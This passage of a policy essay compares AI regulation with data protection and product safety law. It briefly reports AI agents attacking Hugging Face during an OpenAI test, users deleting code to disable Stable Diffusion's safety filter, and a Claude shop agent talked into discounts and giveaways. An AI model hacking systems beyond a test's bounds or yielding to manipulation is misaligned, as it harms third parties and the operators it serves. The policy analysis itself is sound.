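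Perhaps the most serious objection is that the wrong rule could make companies less safe. Developers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it could do, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face incident. A law that banned such tests would prevent accidents during testing but might leave a company unaware that it was about to release a dangerous model. Restrictions on research could also slow work on safeguards.

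These objections apply much more strongly to requiring government permission for each experiment than to requiring precautions. A company can isolate a hacking test, record what its agents do and have someone watch the alerts without knowing every future use of a model. The summer's incidents are good evidence for requiring such precautions because the missing ones were fairly specific. They are weaker evidence for banning whole classes of systems, since running the same tests more carefully might have prevented most of the damage.

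Duties during development would still do little about biased hiring or most fraud. A developer could run safe experiments and then sell a model that criminals find useful. These duties can fill a gap in purpose-based regulation, but they can't replace rules for later stages.

### When nobody controls the copies

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still control access to it after release, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can't switch off other people's copies. Anthropic, for example, blocked access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to the US export controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the controls required a licence for any foreign user, even one inside the United States, and that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time.

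Safeguards in published models are also easy to defeat. Anderljung and Hazell report that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a few lines of code. A rule that requires developers to control dangerous abilities therefore has to apply before publication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that current governance frameworks are not equipped to deal with the risks of published models.

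Later enforcement has to reach the people who run the copies. Regulators can identify and inspect hospitals, banks and employers, whether the model they use is open or closed. An anonymous person who runs a model at home is much harder to reach. OpenAI could close the accounts of the Russian and Iranian propagandists it found, but no company watches what someone does with a private copy. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a provider could mark a model's text so that investigators can trace it. Someone with the weights could probably turn the marking off, and rewriting the text with another model might also remove it.

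Governments can still control some of the other things an attacker needs. Cloud companies already check customers against government lists, and Anderljung and Hazell suggest extending these checks to other people likely to misuse computing power. Export rules can restrict the ingredients for chemical weapons. Such controls work best when an attacker has to rent a data centre to run the model or obtain rare materials to commit the crime, and are much weaker against a fraudster who needs only a laptop and an email account.

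The game between developer and specialist is a poor guide to open-weight models, because its results require the developer to receive some of the specialist's revenue, and many publishers of open weights receive none. Such a publisher can't profit by leaving safety work to specialists, so a weak rule on specialists' products wouldn't backfire in the same way. But the publisher also lacks the financial reason to invest in safety that the game gives every developer, which strengthens the case for requiring tests before publication.

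A test requirement in one country can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a similar model, but upstream testing can still give defenders advance warning. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, found in 2024 that the abilities of closed models were good indicators of what open-weight models might later do. It recommended independent or government audits of certain closed models.

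### Evidence about where control works

Investigators could trace each serious incident back through the four stages and identify where a specific precaution would have stopped it. They would also need to estimate the precaution's cost and how much legitimate work it would block. Isolating OpenAI's test would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face with little burden on anyone else. The failures in the sepsis simulation would belong to the deployment stage, when a company assembles its team of agents. A large collection of such cases, weighted by severity, would show which stage deserves the most attention.

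For open-weight models, the value of a rule at the publication stage depends on how much danger publication adds. NTIA said it was unclear how the risk from altering an open model compared with the risk from tricking a closed one, and that the answer might depend on the model's size and the user's expertise. Researchers could give people of similar skill an open model, a closed model or only ordinary internet access, and measure their progress on a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as an attack. Controls on publication would prevent little if the people with an open model did no better than the others, but a check before publication would be far more valuable if they did much better.

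The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses, which begin to apply to listed uses in December 2027, could be used to test the backfiring result. Researchers could measure the safety of the models that software companies buy before and after that date. If developers did less safety work and left more to their customers, that would support Laufer and colleagues, but if they did more, that would fit Tsoy's analysis better. The most useful comparison would involve models below the EU's threshold for the most capable ones, because developers above it already have to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

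## What data protection law shows about limits on purpose

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts how organisations use personal data, based on the purposes for which they collected it. It applies to honest organisations as well as dishonest ones, and it has given lawmakers years of experience with purpose-based rules.

### The stated purpose and the compatibility test

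Data protection law includes a principle called purpose limitation. Under this principle, as reprinted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), an organisation must collect personal data (any information about an identifiable person) for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way incompatible with them. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, must settle the purpose by the time it collects the data.

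A controller can still use old data for a new purpose. If the people concerned haven't consented to the new purpose and no law provides for it, the controller has to judge whether it is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors to consider.

Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect loyalty programme data to train models, but often want to reuse it for that. Suppose a supermarket records what its cardholders buy so that it can give them discounts, and later considers training two models on the records. One would forecast how much milk each shop needs. The other would estimate each customer's health, so that the supermarket could sell the estimates to an insurer.

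| What the controller considers | Forecasting milk sales | Selling health estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Fairly close, since both concern running the shops | Distant |
| Context in which it collected the data | Customers would probably expect a shop to plan its stock. | Customers would probably be surprised. |
| Sensitivity of the data | Milk purchases reveal little about anyone. | Purchases of medicine can reveal an illness. |
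| Consequences for the customers | The shop runs out of milk less often. | Some customers pay more for insurance. |
| Safeguards | The supermarket can remove names before training. | The insurer needs the names. |

The milk forecast would probably pass the compatibility test, but the health estimates would almost certainly fail it, so the supermarket would need its customers' consent to sell them. It would need consent even if it sincerely believed that the insurer would reward people who eat well, because good intentions don't make the new purpose compatible.

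### Duties that depend on risk

The GDPR also contains duties that grow with the harm an organisation could do. The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary, identify the risks and say how it will reduce them. If the risk would remain high, it must consult the regulator before starting. Security measures must also be appropriate to the risk. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of training slides, labels the GDPR "partially risk-based".

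A hospital needs both kinds of rule. Patients suffer if thieves steal their poorly protected records, even if the hospital only ever used those records for treatment. Good security also doesn't help them if the hospital itself sells the records to an advertiser. The law treats a change of purpose as more serious. The maximum fine for violating purpose limitation is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the maximum for skipping an impact assessment is half that.

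However, an impact assessment is narrower than the tests that supporters of risk-based AI rules want. The controller considers how its own planned use could affect people, while a developer testing a frontier model for hacking ability has to consider what anyone could do with it. The GDPR is therefore good evidence that a law can combine limits on purpose with precautions against risk, but weaker evidence about rules for systems that have no particular use yet.

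### The American argument of 2014

In 2014, American policymakers had an argument about data that closely resembles the present one about AI. That May, President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists and executives, published *Big Data and Privacy*. It recommended that policy focus more on how people actually use data and less on how they collect and analyse it.

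The advisers thought consent had stopped working, because nobody can read a notice for every phone, camera and website that gathers data about them. Often nobody had foreseen the most valuable uses when the data was collected, so a limit set then would block them. Harmless-looking records could also reveal sensitive facts when combined. The advisers believed the law should apply when someone uses the results in a way that affects people, such as refusing them a job.

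Craig Mundie, a Microsoft executive who sat on the council, had made a similar case earlier that year in *Foreign Affairs*. In his essay *Privacy Pragmatism*, he proposed that personal data travel in an electronic wrapper that recorded the permitted uses. Software could open the data only for those uses, and people who broke the rules would face penalties. Mundie's version of use regulation thus included a technical control that worked before any harm occurred.

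Chris Hoofnagle, who taught privacy law at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in Slate with *The Potemkinism of Privacy Pragmatism*. He argued that regulating only use would in practice mean deregulation, since companies could collect whatever data they liked. He also warned that companies could later challenge the limits on use as violations of free speech. This worry was realistic, because in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the US Supreme Court had struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors.

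Mundie's subtitle was *Focus on Data Use, Not Data Collection*, and Perault's 2025 essay is called *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Supporters of use rules argue in both cases that nobody can list in advance all the purposes a store of data or a general-purpose model can serve, so the law should wait until someone applies it. Critics answer that by then a company already has the power to do harm, and that outsiders will struggle to see how it uses that power. In both debates, people from companies or investors that would benefit from lighter rules on collection or development have argued for regulating use instead.

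The comparison between data and AI is imperfect. Stored data does nothing until a person or a program uses it, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the model had any customers. A rule that applies only to use is therefore riskier for AI than it was for data. But collecting data about people can harm them even if nobody uses it, because people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Training a model on text that its writers have licensed for the purpose need not affect anyone in that way. Hoofnagle expected companies to raise the free-speech objection against limits on use, but in the AI debate it is mostly a problem for rules that would require a licence to publish a model.

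### A list of permitted purposes

The United States already had a law of the kind Mundie wanted. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs agencies that compile records of people's debts and payments. It puts few limits on what they collect, but it lets them supply a report only for purposes it lists, which include decisions about credit, jobs, insurance and certain government licences. An agency may not, for example, supply a report to satisfy a customer's curiosity about a neighbour.

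Credit reporting agencies must require each new customer to identify itself, certify why it wants the reports and promise to use them for nothing else. An employer also needs the job applicant's written permission. If a lender turns someone down because of a report, it must tell them which agency supplied the report. That person can then see their file and dispute mistakes, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

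In US credit reporting law, Congress lists the permitted purposes, while under the GDPR the controller specifies its own. A credit agency therefore can't escape the limit by describing its purpose more broadly. But Congress has to foresee which uses will be legitimate and change the list when it gets one wrong.

Limits on use also can't ensure that the underlying data is accurate. The Act has a separate duty of accuracy, but the FTC found in a 2013 study that about one in five consumers had an error in at least one of their three main credit reports. An honest lender with a permitted purpose can still refuse a loan because the applicant's report wrongly lists somebody else's debt. This supports Hoofnagle's view that rules on use need rules on collection alongside them.

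### Extending purpose limitation to models

The GDPR protects personal data, but a trained model may not contain any. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier argue in their 2024 preprint, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, that this leaves a serious gap.

They imagine a university hospital that wants to diagnose depression from a person's voice. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to help improve treatment, the hospital removes anything that identifies them, and researchers train a working model. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which runs it on calls to its hotline to help decide whom to charge more.

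If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR doesn't restrict the sale. The regulation applies again when the insurer analyses a particular caller, but people who need insurance may feel they have to consent. The insurer could also feed the prediction into a larger risk calculation without storing or displaying a diagnosis. This use of voice analysis is plausible, since heise online's *AI models* reports that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's research found a company offering software to recognise depressed job applicants by their voices.

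Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules:

- People may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data.
- Anyone who trains a model on a dataset must prove why it was originally collected and keep to those purposes, even if the data is now anonymous.

The second rule is meant to stop the hospital from giving the anonymous recordings to the insurer, which could then train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a British health database that shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

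Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's best argument against relying on the GDPR is that purpose limitation gives the patients some control over their own data but doesn't protect the caller whom the insurer rejects. That caller was never a patient at the hospital and had no say in how it trained the model. The two also complain that controllers decide for themselves, using vague criteria, whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, and that research gets exemptions even though a company may later take over the results.

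Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote about a draft of the AI Act, but much of their criticism still applies. The Act relies on the provider's intended purpose, an idea from product law. The final version lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance among its high-risk uses, so the insurer's tool would have to meet the Act's requirements once they take effect. Its provider would have to document why the training data was originally collected. But they object that having to disclose the original purpose is different from having to respect it. Their proposal would forbid the insurer's use of the model, which the Act would only regulate.

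The proposal makes good sense for a model like this one. The hospital knows why it collected the recordings, the model does one job, and a buyer can easily tell that pricing insurance is a different job.

### Why a general-purpose model seems unable to comply

Limiting data to its original purpose makes much less sense for a model trained on text from millions of websites. A cook published a recipe so that people could make dinner, a patient wrote in a forum to get support, and a programmer posted a CV to find work. If a model trained on all three may serve only the purposes for which people provided its data, no use fits every source, so both correcting a student's grammar and pricing insurance would be unlawful.

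Taken literally, the rule would therefore ban general-purpose models, regardless of how dangerous a particular model was. This would prevent some harmful uses but also stop a great many harmless ones. Some people who think developers should never have trained on other people's writing might still welcome the ban.

A softer version doesn't solve the problem. In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) ask only that a model's purposes be compatible with those of its training data, which would let one hospital pass its model to another. The developer of a general-purpose model would still have to compare it with millions of different purposes. Declaring a narrow purpose would make the model unlawful. The developer could instead declare a very broad one, such as answering questions, but that would also allow an insurer to ask the model whether a caller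 sounds depressed.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect exceptionally large models to go through a registration scheme, and they do not call for a ban. Anyone who trains or reuses a model would have to assess how others might use it, including in unintended ways. If they found a possible high-risk use, they would have to enter the model in a public register and would also need an authority's permission to publish the weights. The authority could instead require them to keep the model on their own servers and admit only users whose purposes are compatible.

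Although the proposal is for purpose limitation, its registration duty is risk-based because it would depend on what a model could do. For general-purpose models, registration is probably the more workable part of the plan, because a developer can test a model's abilities but can't reconstruct why each of its sources was created.

### How European regulators treat AI training

European regulators have been much more lenient than Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would be. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) at the request of the Irish regulator. The EDPB accepts that a developer may not know a model's final use when training begins, but says regulators should still expect "a certain degree of detail" about the purpose. For example, the developer could describe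 the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the developer plans to sell it or keep it for internal use.

The developer of a general-purpose model can probably provide that much. But the opinion doesn't analyze the compatibility test, noting only that it may be relevant and that regulators should assess whether it applies. This gives little help to a social media company that wants to train on posts its users wrote years ago, because its most important question is whether training is compatible with the purpose the posts were collected for.

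Developers separately need a legal basis for using personal data. They often rely on "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The EDPB says that the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, that the processing must be necessary for it, and that people's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.

The EDPB's opinion supports Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's account of the gap. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to running the model, as long as this involves no personal data. But the opinion also weakens their argument, because the EDPB says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of getting the data back out must be insignificant, and regulators should check this case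 by case. Some models that companies treat as free of personal data may therefore still fall under the GDPR.

The EDPB returned to the subject in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They confirm that purpose limitation applies to people who scrape personal data, or copy it automatically from websites, to train models. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out two limits acknowledged in the draft. A controller may not always know what it has collected, and nobody can yet easily remove what a model has learned. These limits make a rule about purpose harder to apply, because a developer can't respect the purpose of data it doesn't know it has, and a regulator who finds a breach after training has few good remedies.

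Regulators are still working out what this means for particular companies. On 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been in contact with several global technology companies in recent weeks about AI agents and related model training.

### Changes under negotiation

The GDPR may soon change, as the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus. The package's delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules is already in force, but its data protection changes are not.

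One proposed amendment to the GDPR would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, opposed this in an April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that by October the Council had agreed on a position that includes the article, with safeguards and a right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and the institutions will then have to negotiate a common text.

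People disagree about how much the article would change. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, calls it "digital expropriation" in *AI*, a statement from his organisation noyb, and expects companies' profits to override people's rights almost automatically. According to KIberblick, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because legitimate interest requires it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the EU's data protection authorities consider the article unnecessary, since the 2024 opinion already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest.

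The other amendment receives less attention but affects purpose limitation more directly. Under the GDPR, reusing data for scientific research already does not count as incompatible with the original purpose. The Commission would add that this holds "independent of the conditions" in Article 6(4), so a researcher could skip the five considerations in the supermarket example. It would also define research to include technological development and work with a commercial aim. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that companies could then present AI development as research and repurpose personal data with less oversight.

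Whether they could is still undecided. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) describes amendments in Parliament that would confirm that training and testing AI can count as research, and others that would exclude it. If the first amendments pass, the supermarket might be able to train its health model under the research rule, although selling the estimates to an insurer would presumably remain a separate purpose. If the others pass, the compatibility test would still apply to most commercial training on old data.

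### Known parties and false purposes

Purpose limits in data protection apply to parties the regulator can find, and they work by binding each party to the purpose it has declared. A supermarket, hospital or credit agency can break these limits without malice, in the course of ordinary business.

Such rules are harder to apply to criminals, who lie about their purposes. ChoicePoint, an American data broker, sold records to customers who posed as legitimate businesses, and the personal financial records of more than 163,000 people were compromised. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to check its customers properly and had supplied credit reports to some who had no permitted purpose. It did not have to show that ChoicePoint wanted to help identity thieves. In 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $10 million in penalties and $5 million to compensate consumers.

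A developer that runs a model on its own servers could accept a similar duty. It has accounts, payment details and records of use, so it can ask customers why they need sensitive abilities and check their answers. Similarly, Anthropic concluded that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do this, because people download copies without declaring a purpose to anyone.

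Even an honest declaration of purpose would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had a legitimate purpose, testing its models, and kept to it. The GDPR requires organisations to keep data secure, which covers the comparable case of a hospital that loses records it holds for a legitimate purpose.

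## What product safety law shows about makers who intend no harm

Someone who attacks a person with a hammer goes to prison, but the hammer's manufacturer also has legal duties, even if it intends no harm. Opponents of rules on AI models often say, wrongly, that lawmakers don't regulate how companies make hammers. Their argument, like Howard's comparison of a model to a pen, appeals to the intuition that the law should punish people who misuse a tool and leave its maker alone.

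### The law on hammers

In November 2023 Stanley Black & Decker recalled about 2.2 million sledgehammers in the United States because the heads could come loose and hit someone. Customers were using the hammers as intended, and the company had nothing to gain from injuring them. US law still requires a manufacturer that learns of such a hazard to report it, and the government can order a recall if the company won't organise one.

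Hammers sold to consumers in the EU must comply with the General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024. The manufacturer must analyse and document a hammer's risks before selling it, and the hammer must be safe under normal and reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. No regulator approves the hammer before sale or decides how long its handle should be, because people understand hammers and an unsafe one can hurt only a few people at a time.

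Rules are stricter where ordinary behaviour makes a product more dangerous. Since 1994, US rules have required disposable lighters to be designed so that at least 85% of the young children in a test panel cannot operate them. Manufacturers do not intend toddlers to use their lighters, but they can foresee that some will try.

The law treats deliberate crime differently. A 2005 US statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their guns, but someone hurt by a defective gun that goes off by itself can still sue. Product law therefore gives some support to the view that AI developers shouldn't be liable for every crime their customers commit, but it still holds companies responsible for how they make their products.

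### Four ideas from a faulty car

In 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling about 2.6 million small cars whose ignition switches turned too easily. A heavy bunch of keys or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The airbags then wouldn't inflate in a crash. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The case illustrates the four main ideas in product law.

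| Idea | Meaning | In the GM case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use for which the maker says a product is meant | Driving |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A use the maker didn't intend but should expect, given how people behave | Hanging a heavy bunch of keys from the ignition |
| Defect | A lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect | A switch that a bunch of keys could turn off |
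| Recall | Getting a product back from its owners, or repairing it for them | Dealers replaced the switches free of charge. |

None of the four depends on what GM intended. In the EU and most American states, a person injured by a defective product can usually claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless or malicious. Intention did matter in a separate criminal case, where prosecutors accused GM of hiding the defect from regulators and customers. GM agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to settle that case.

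Some GM employees had known about the faulty ignition switch for around ten years before the recall. A duty to fix dangerous products doesn't help much while the company that knows about the danger keeps quiet, which is one reason to give regulators their own sources of information.

### Liability for faulty software

The EU is about to apply the same approach to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether a downloaded program was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces.

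Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to calculate doses, and an update makes it give a patient too much insulin. The patient can sue the pump's manufacturer, and any other company that supplied the faulty software, without showing that anyone was careless. A court can order either company to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the court can presume one once the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer remains liable even if a criminal caused the overdose by exploiting a security flaw that made the pump defective.

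The directive also covers products that change after sale. A court considers a product's ability to learn when deciding whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software is liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. American lawyers still find such products difficult to handle, and JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes traditional product liability as a poor fit for systems that keep learning.

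Victims can claim under this directive for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool therefore has no claim under it. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if a defect in the software causes damage.

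Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence. Where it applies, victims of the least predictable failures bear their own losses, even though the maker earned money from the product.

### How the AI Act adapts product law

The AI Act applies the same ideas earlier, before anyone has been hurt. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act combines outright bans with checks modelled on EU product safety law. A company's obligations depend mostly on what its system is for.

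| Category | Example | What the law demands | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Inferring employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this, apart from narrow exceptions. | February 2025 for most bans |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | Ranking job applicants | The provider must check the system before sale, and its users have duties too. | 2 December 2027 |
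| High-risk systems in regulated products | AI that controls a safety function in a medical device | The same checks, alongside the existing rules for the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that could mislead people | A customer service chatbot | The provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. | 2 August 2026 |
| Most other systems | A spam filter | No specific safety duties | None |

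The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and make the system suitably accurate and secure. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, but it usually assesses its own compliance. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances, and no regulator has to approve a system before sale.

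Sorting systems by purpose is harder than it looks in the table. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 exercise in which experts couldn't clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The experts were working with a draft of the Act, and the Commission's newer guidelines settle some of the doubts. But a company that is unsure which category its system belongs to will still have trouble working out its duties.

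### Why general-purpose models needed separate duties

A manufacturer tests a product by deciding what it is for and checking whether it does that safely. The provider of a hiring tool can measure how often the tool rejects qualified applicants. The developer of the general-purpose model the tool is built on would have to test the model for every use a customer might find.

Lawmakers added the separate rules for such models so late in the negotiations that the provisions were vague. Europe's standards bodies couldn't fill in the details quickly enough, so the legislature relied on a code of practice instead. More than 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners contributed to it over nine months, and it came out in July 2025.

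Every developer of a general-purpose model has some duties about documentation and copyright, with exemptions for certain open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, have four more:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models.
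- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The Code of Practice names four risks that each of these developers must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

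Developers must also look for other systemic risks, then decide whether the total risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what their tests may have missed. If it isn't, they must restrict the model or keep it off the market. The Code is voluntary, but the Act presumes that a developer who follows it is complying with the law. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

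These duties concern what a product could do instead of whether it is safe for its purpose. But they leave much of that judgment to the developer, who chooses "appropriate" tests and safeguards and then justifies the choice.

### Ebers's criticism

The legal scholar Martin Ebers thinks the duties for the most capable models contradict the Act's stated risk-based approach. In his view, a truly risk-based law regulates applications rather than technology, and sets the burden according to how likely a particular use is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Nobody can assess this for a model that has no particular use.

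He also finds the Act inconsistent because it defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but systemic risk by its effect on the EU market or on society as a whole. Before the Code of Practice was finished, he complained that developers had no guidance on which risks counted or how to reduce them.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly advises regulators to choose their targets based on what AI systems do and the consequences. It supports basing the level of scrutiny on a system's technical properties only in narrow circumstances.

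Part of this dispute is about the word "risk-based", which Ebers uses in the Act's wider sense, where most of the rules depend on how a system is used. His more important claim is that regulators should assess the danger only once a system has an application. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a strong counterexample. The models did serious damage before anyone had sold them for any purpose, so a law that regulated only applications would have had no application to classify.

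The Code names four risks and requires developers to set criteria for accepting them, which resolves much of the complaint about guidance. Ebers wanted the Commission to revise the threshold in light of evidence and to develop a common method for assessing systemic risk, but he didn't ask for the duties to be repealed. Part of that method is still missing because nobody can reliably calculate the probability that people will lose control of a model. A developer who states that this risk is acceptable is therefore relying on judgement.

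Ebers is more convincing when he says that the AI Act neglects benefits. The EU's law on medical devices lets a manufacturer accept a risk if the benefits to patients outweigh it. A diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can follow might pass that test if it were much more accurate than a transparent one. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. Benefits would also matter if the Commission recalled a model, because hospitals and schools that used it safely would lose it too.

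His criticism also applies to the purpose-based part of the Act. Lawmakers fixed the list of high-risk uses in advance and, he argues, without much evidence. The list can therefore cover a harmless tool that only finds duplicate records, while the Act excludes military AI. The tool's provider has to document why the tool qualifies for an exemption.

### Howell's criticism

In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, Bronwyn Howell (2024) objects to treating AI as a manufactured product. She writes that a carmaker has to make a car fit for transport, but nobody expects the carmaker to stop a suicide bomber from driving one into a crowded market. If the law required this, carmakers could never let a car out of their control. She thinks the AI Act and similar rules place that kind of duty on AI developers and will stop them from sharing models for others to improve.

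In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) also argues that risk management can't prevent harm that nobody can foresee. Managing risk means dealing with outcomes that people can list and roughly measure, but she says generative AI enters human systems that nobody fully understands. She considers some harm inevitable while society learns, and prefers rules for specific uses. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* draws on her work to reject drug-style approval for AI models, on the grounds that a drug, unlike an AI model, has fixed chemical properties and bounded risks.

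Product law has already dealt with a version of the first argument. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), GM argued that it didn't have to design cars to be safe in collisions because colliding was not their intended purpose. A federal appeals court disagreed. It held that collisions were foreseeable, so GM had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused. GM didn't have to predict who would crash or where, and a developer that tests a model's hacking ability doesn't have to predict the target either.

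The comparison with a suicide bomber's car is also misleading for the most dangerous AI abilities, because the bomber could just as easily use another make of car. A model that gave him expertise he lacked would be more like the explosives. EU law restricts public sales of certain chemicals that can be made into explosives, even though most buyers are not terrorists.

The argument from uncertainty is harder to answer, because no test covers a danger that nobody has thought of. Product law addresses such dangers through monitoring after sale and recalls of products that turn out to be dangerous. The commentary in Fortune proposes a similar approach for AI, a safety management system that would evaluate models continuously in real use instead of certifying them once. This could work for a model on the developer's own servers. It would do much less for open-weight models, which nobody can recall,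 so Howell has good reason to worry about how product-style rules would affect them.

Howell prefers rules on specific uses, but a legislator who writes a rule for hospitals also has to guess what will go wrong in them. If some harm is inevitable, the law must also settle who pays for it. The Product Liability Directive puts much of the cost on the manufacturer, but its exception for undiscoverable defects applies to the kind of harm Howell describes.

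### A dangerous model that isn't general enough

The separate duties cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised model can be dangerous without being subject to them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein-design model that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and predicts the rest. ESM3 could help researchers develop vaccines and treatments. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could also make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, and anyone can download the smallest version.

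They conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3. To count as general-purpose, a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't specify whether performing many different tasks within biology is enough. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, as a criterion, and they exclude models trained only to play chess or simulate physical systems. ESM3 works with proteins rather than human language.

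Parts of the Act support the opposite conclusion. Its preamble mentions the danger of making weapons easier to develop, and an annex lists biological sequences among the types of data to consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can add a model to that category even if it was trained with too little computing power to qualify automatically, but only if the model is general-purpose.

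How much this gap matters depends on how useful such models are to an attacker, which researchers dispute. Qureshi and colleagues call their own ratings subjective and cite other experts who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger. The legal problem is clearer. The purpose-based rules don't list protein design as a high-risk use, and the capability-based rules exclude this model because its abilities are too narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could change its interpretation without new legislation.

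### Agents that run a shop

AI agents fit the Act badly for a different reason. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office. The agent found suppliers and stocked what people asked for, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave employees large discounts when they asked. A later version did much better in the office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

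Gardhouse and colleagues use this experiment to show how an agent can do some tasks well and fail unpredictably at others. Shopkeeping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the strictest rules may not apply to such an agent. The developer of the underlying model has duties if the model is capable enough, but the developer can't foresee every tool and permission a customer will give an agent, and the danger depends largely on those.

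The rules on human oversight are also written for machines that someone can stop safely. A high-risk system needs something like a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state, but stopping an agent doesn't recover money it has already sent to a fraudster. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act requires the provider to design and explain ways to oversee a high-risk system, but doesn't clearly require the deployer to use them all. The Code of Practice lists loss of control as a risk but offers little on how to stop an agent.

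They suggest that regulators pay more attention to the tools and permissions that agents receive, and collect incident information in one place. The first suggestion is consistent with the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which the way a company organised a team of agents had a large effect on safety. Ordinary contract law is probably enough for a badly run shop, but the gap is more worrying for agents that handle payments or critical equipment and don't clearly fall under a listed use.

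### What changed in 2026

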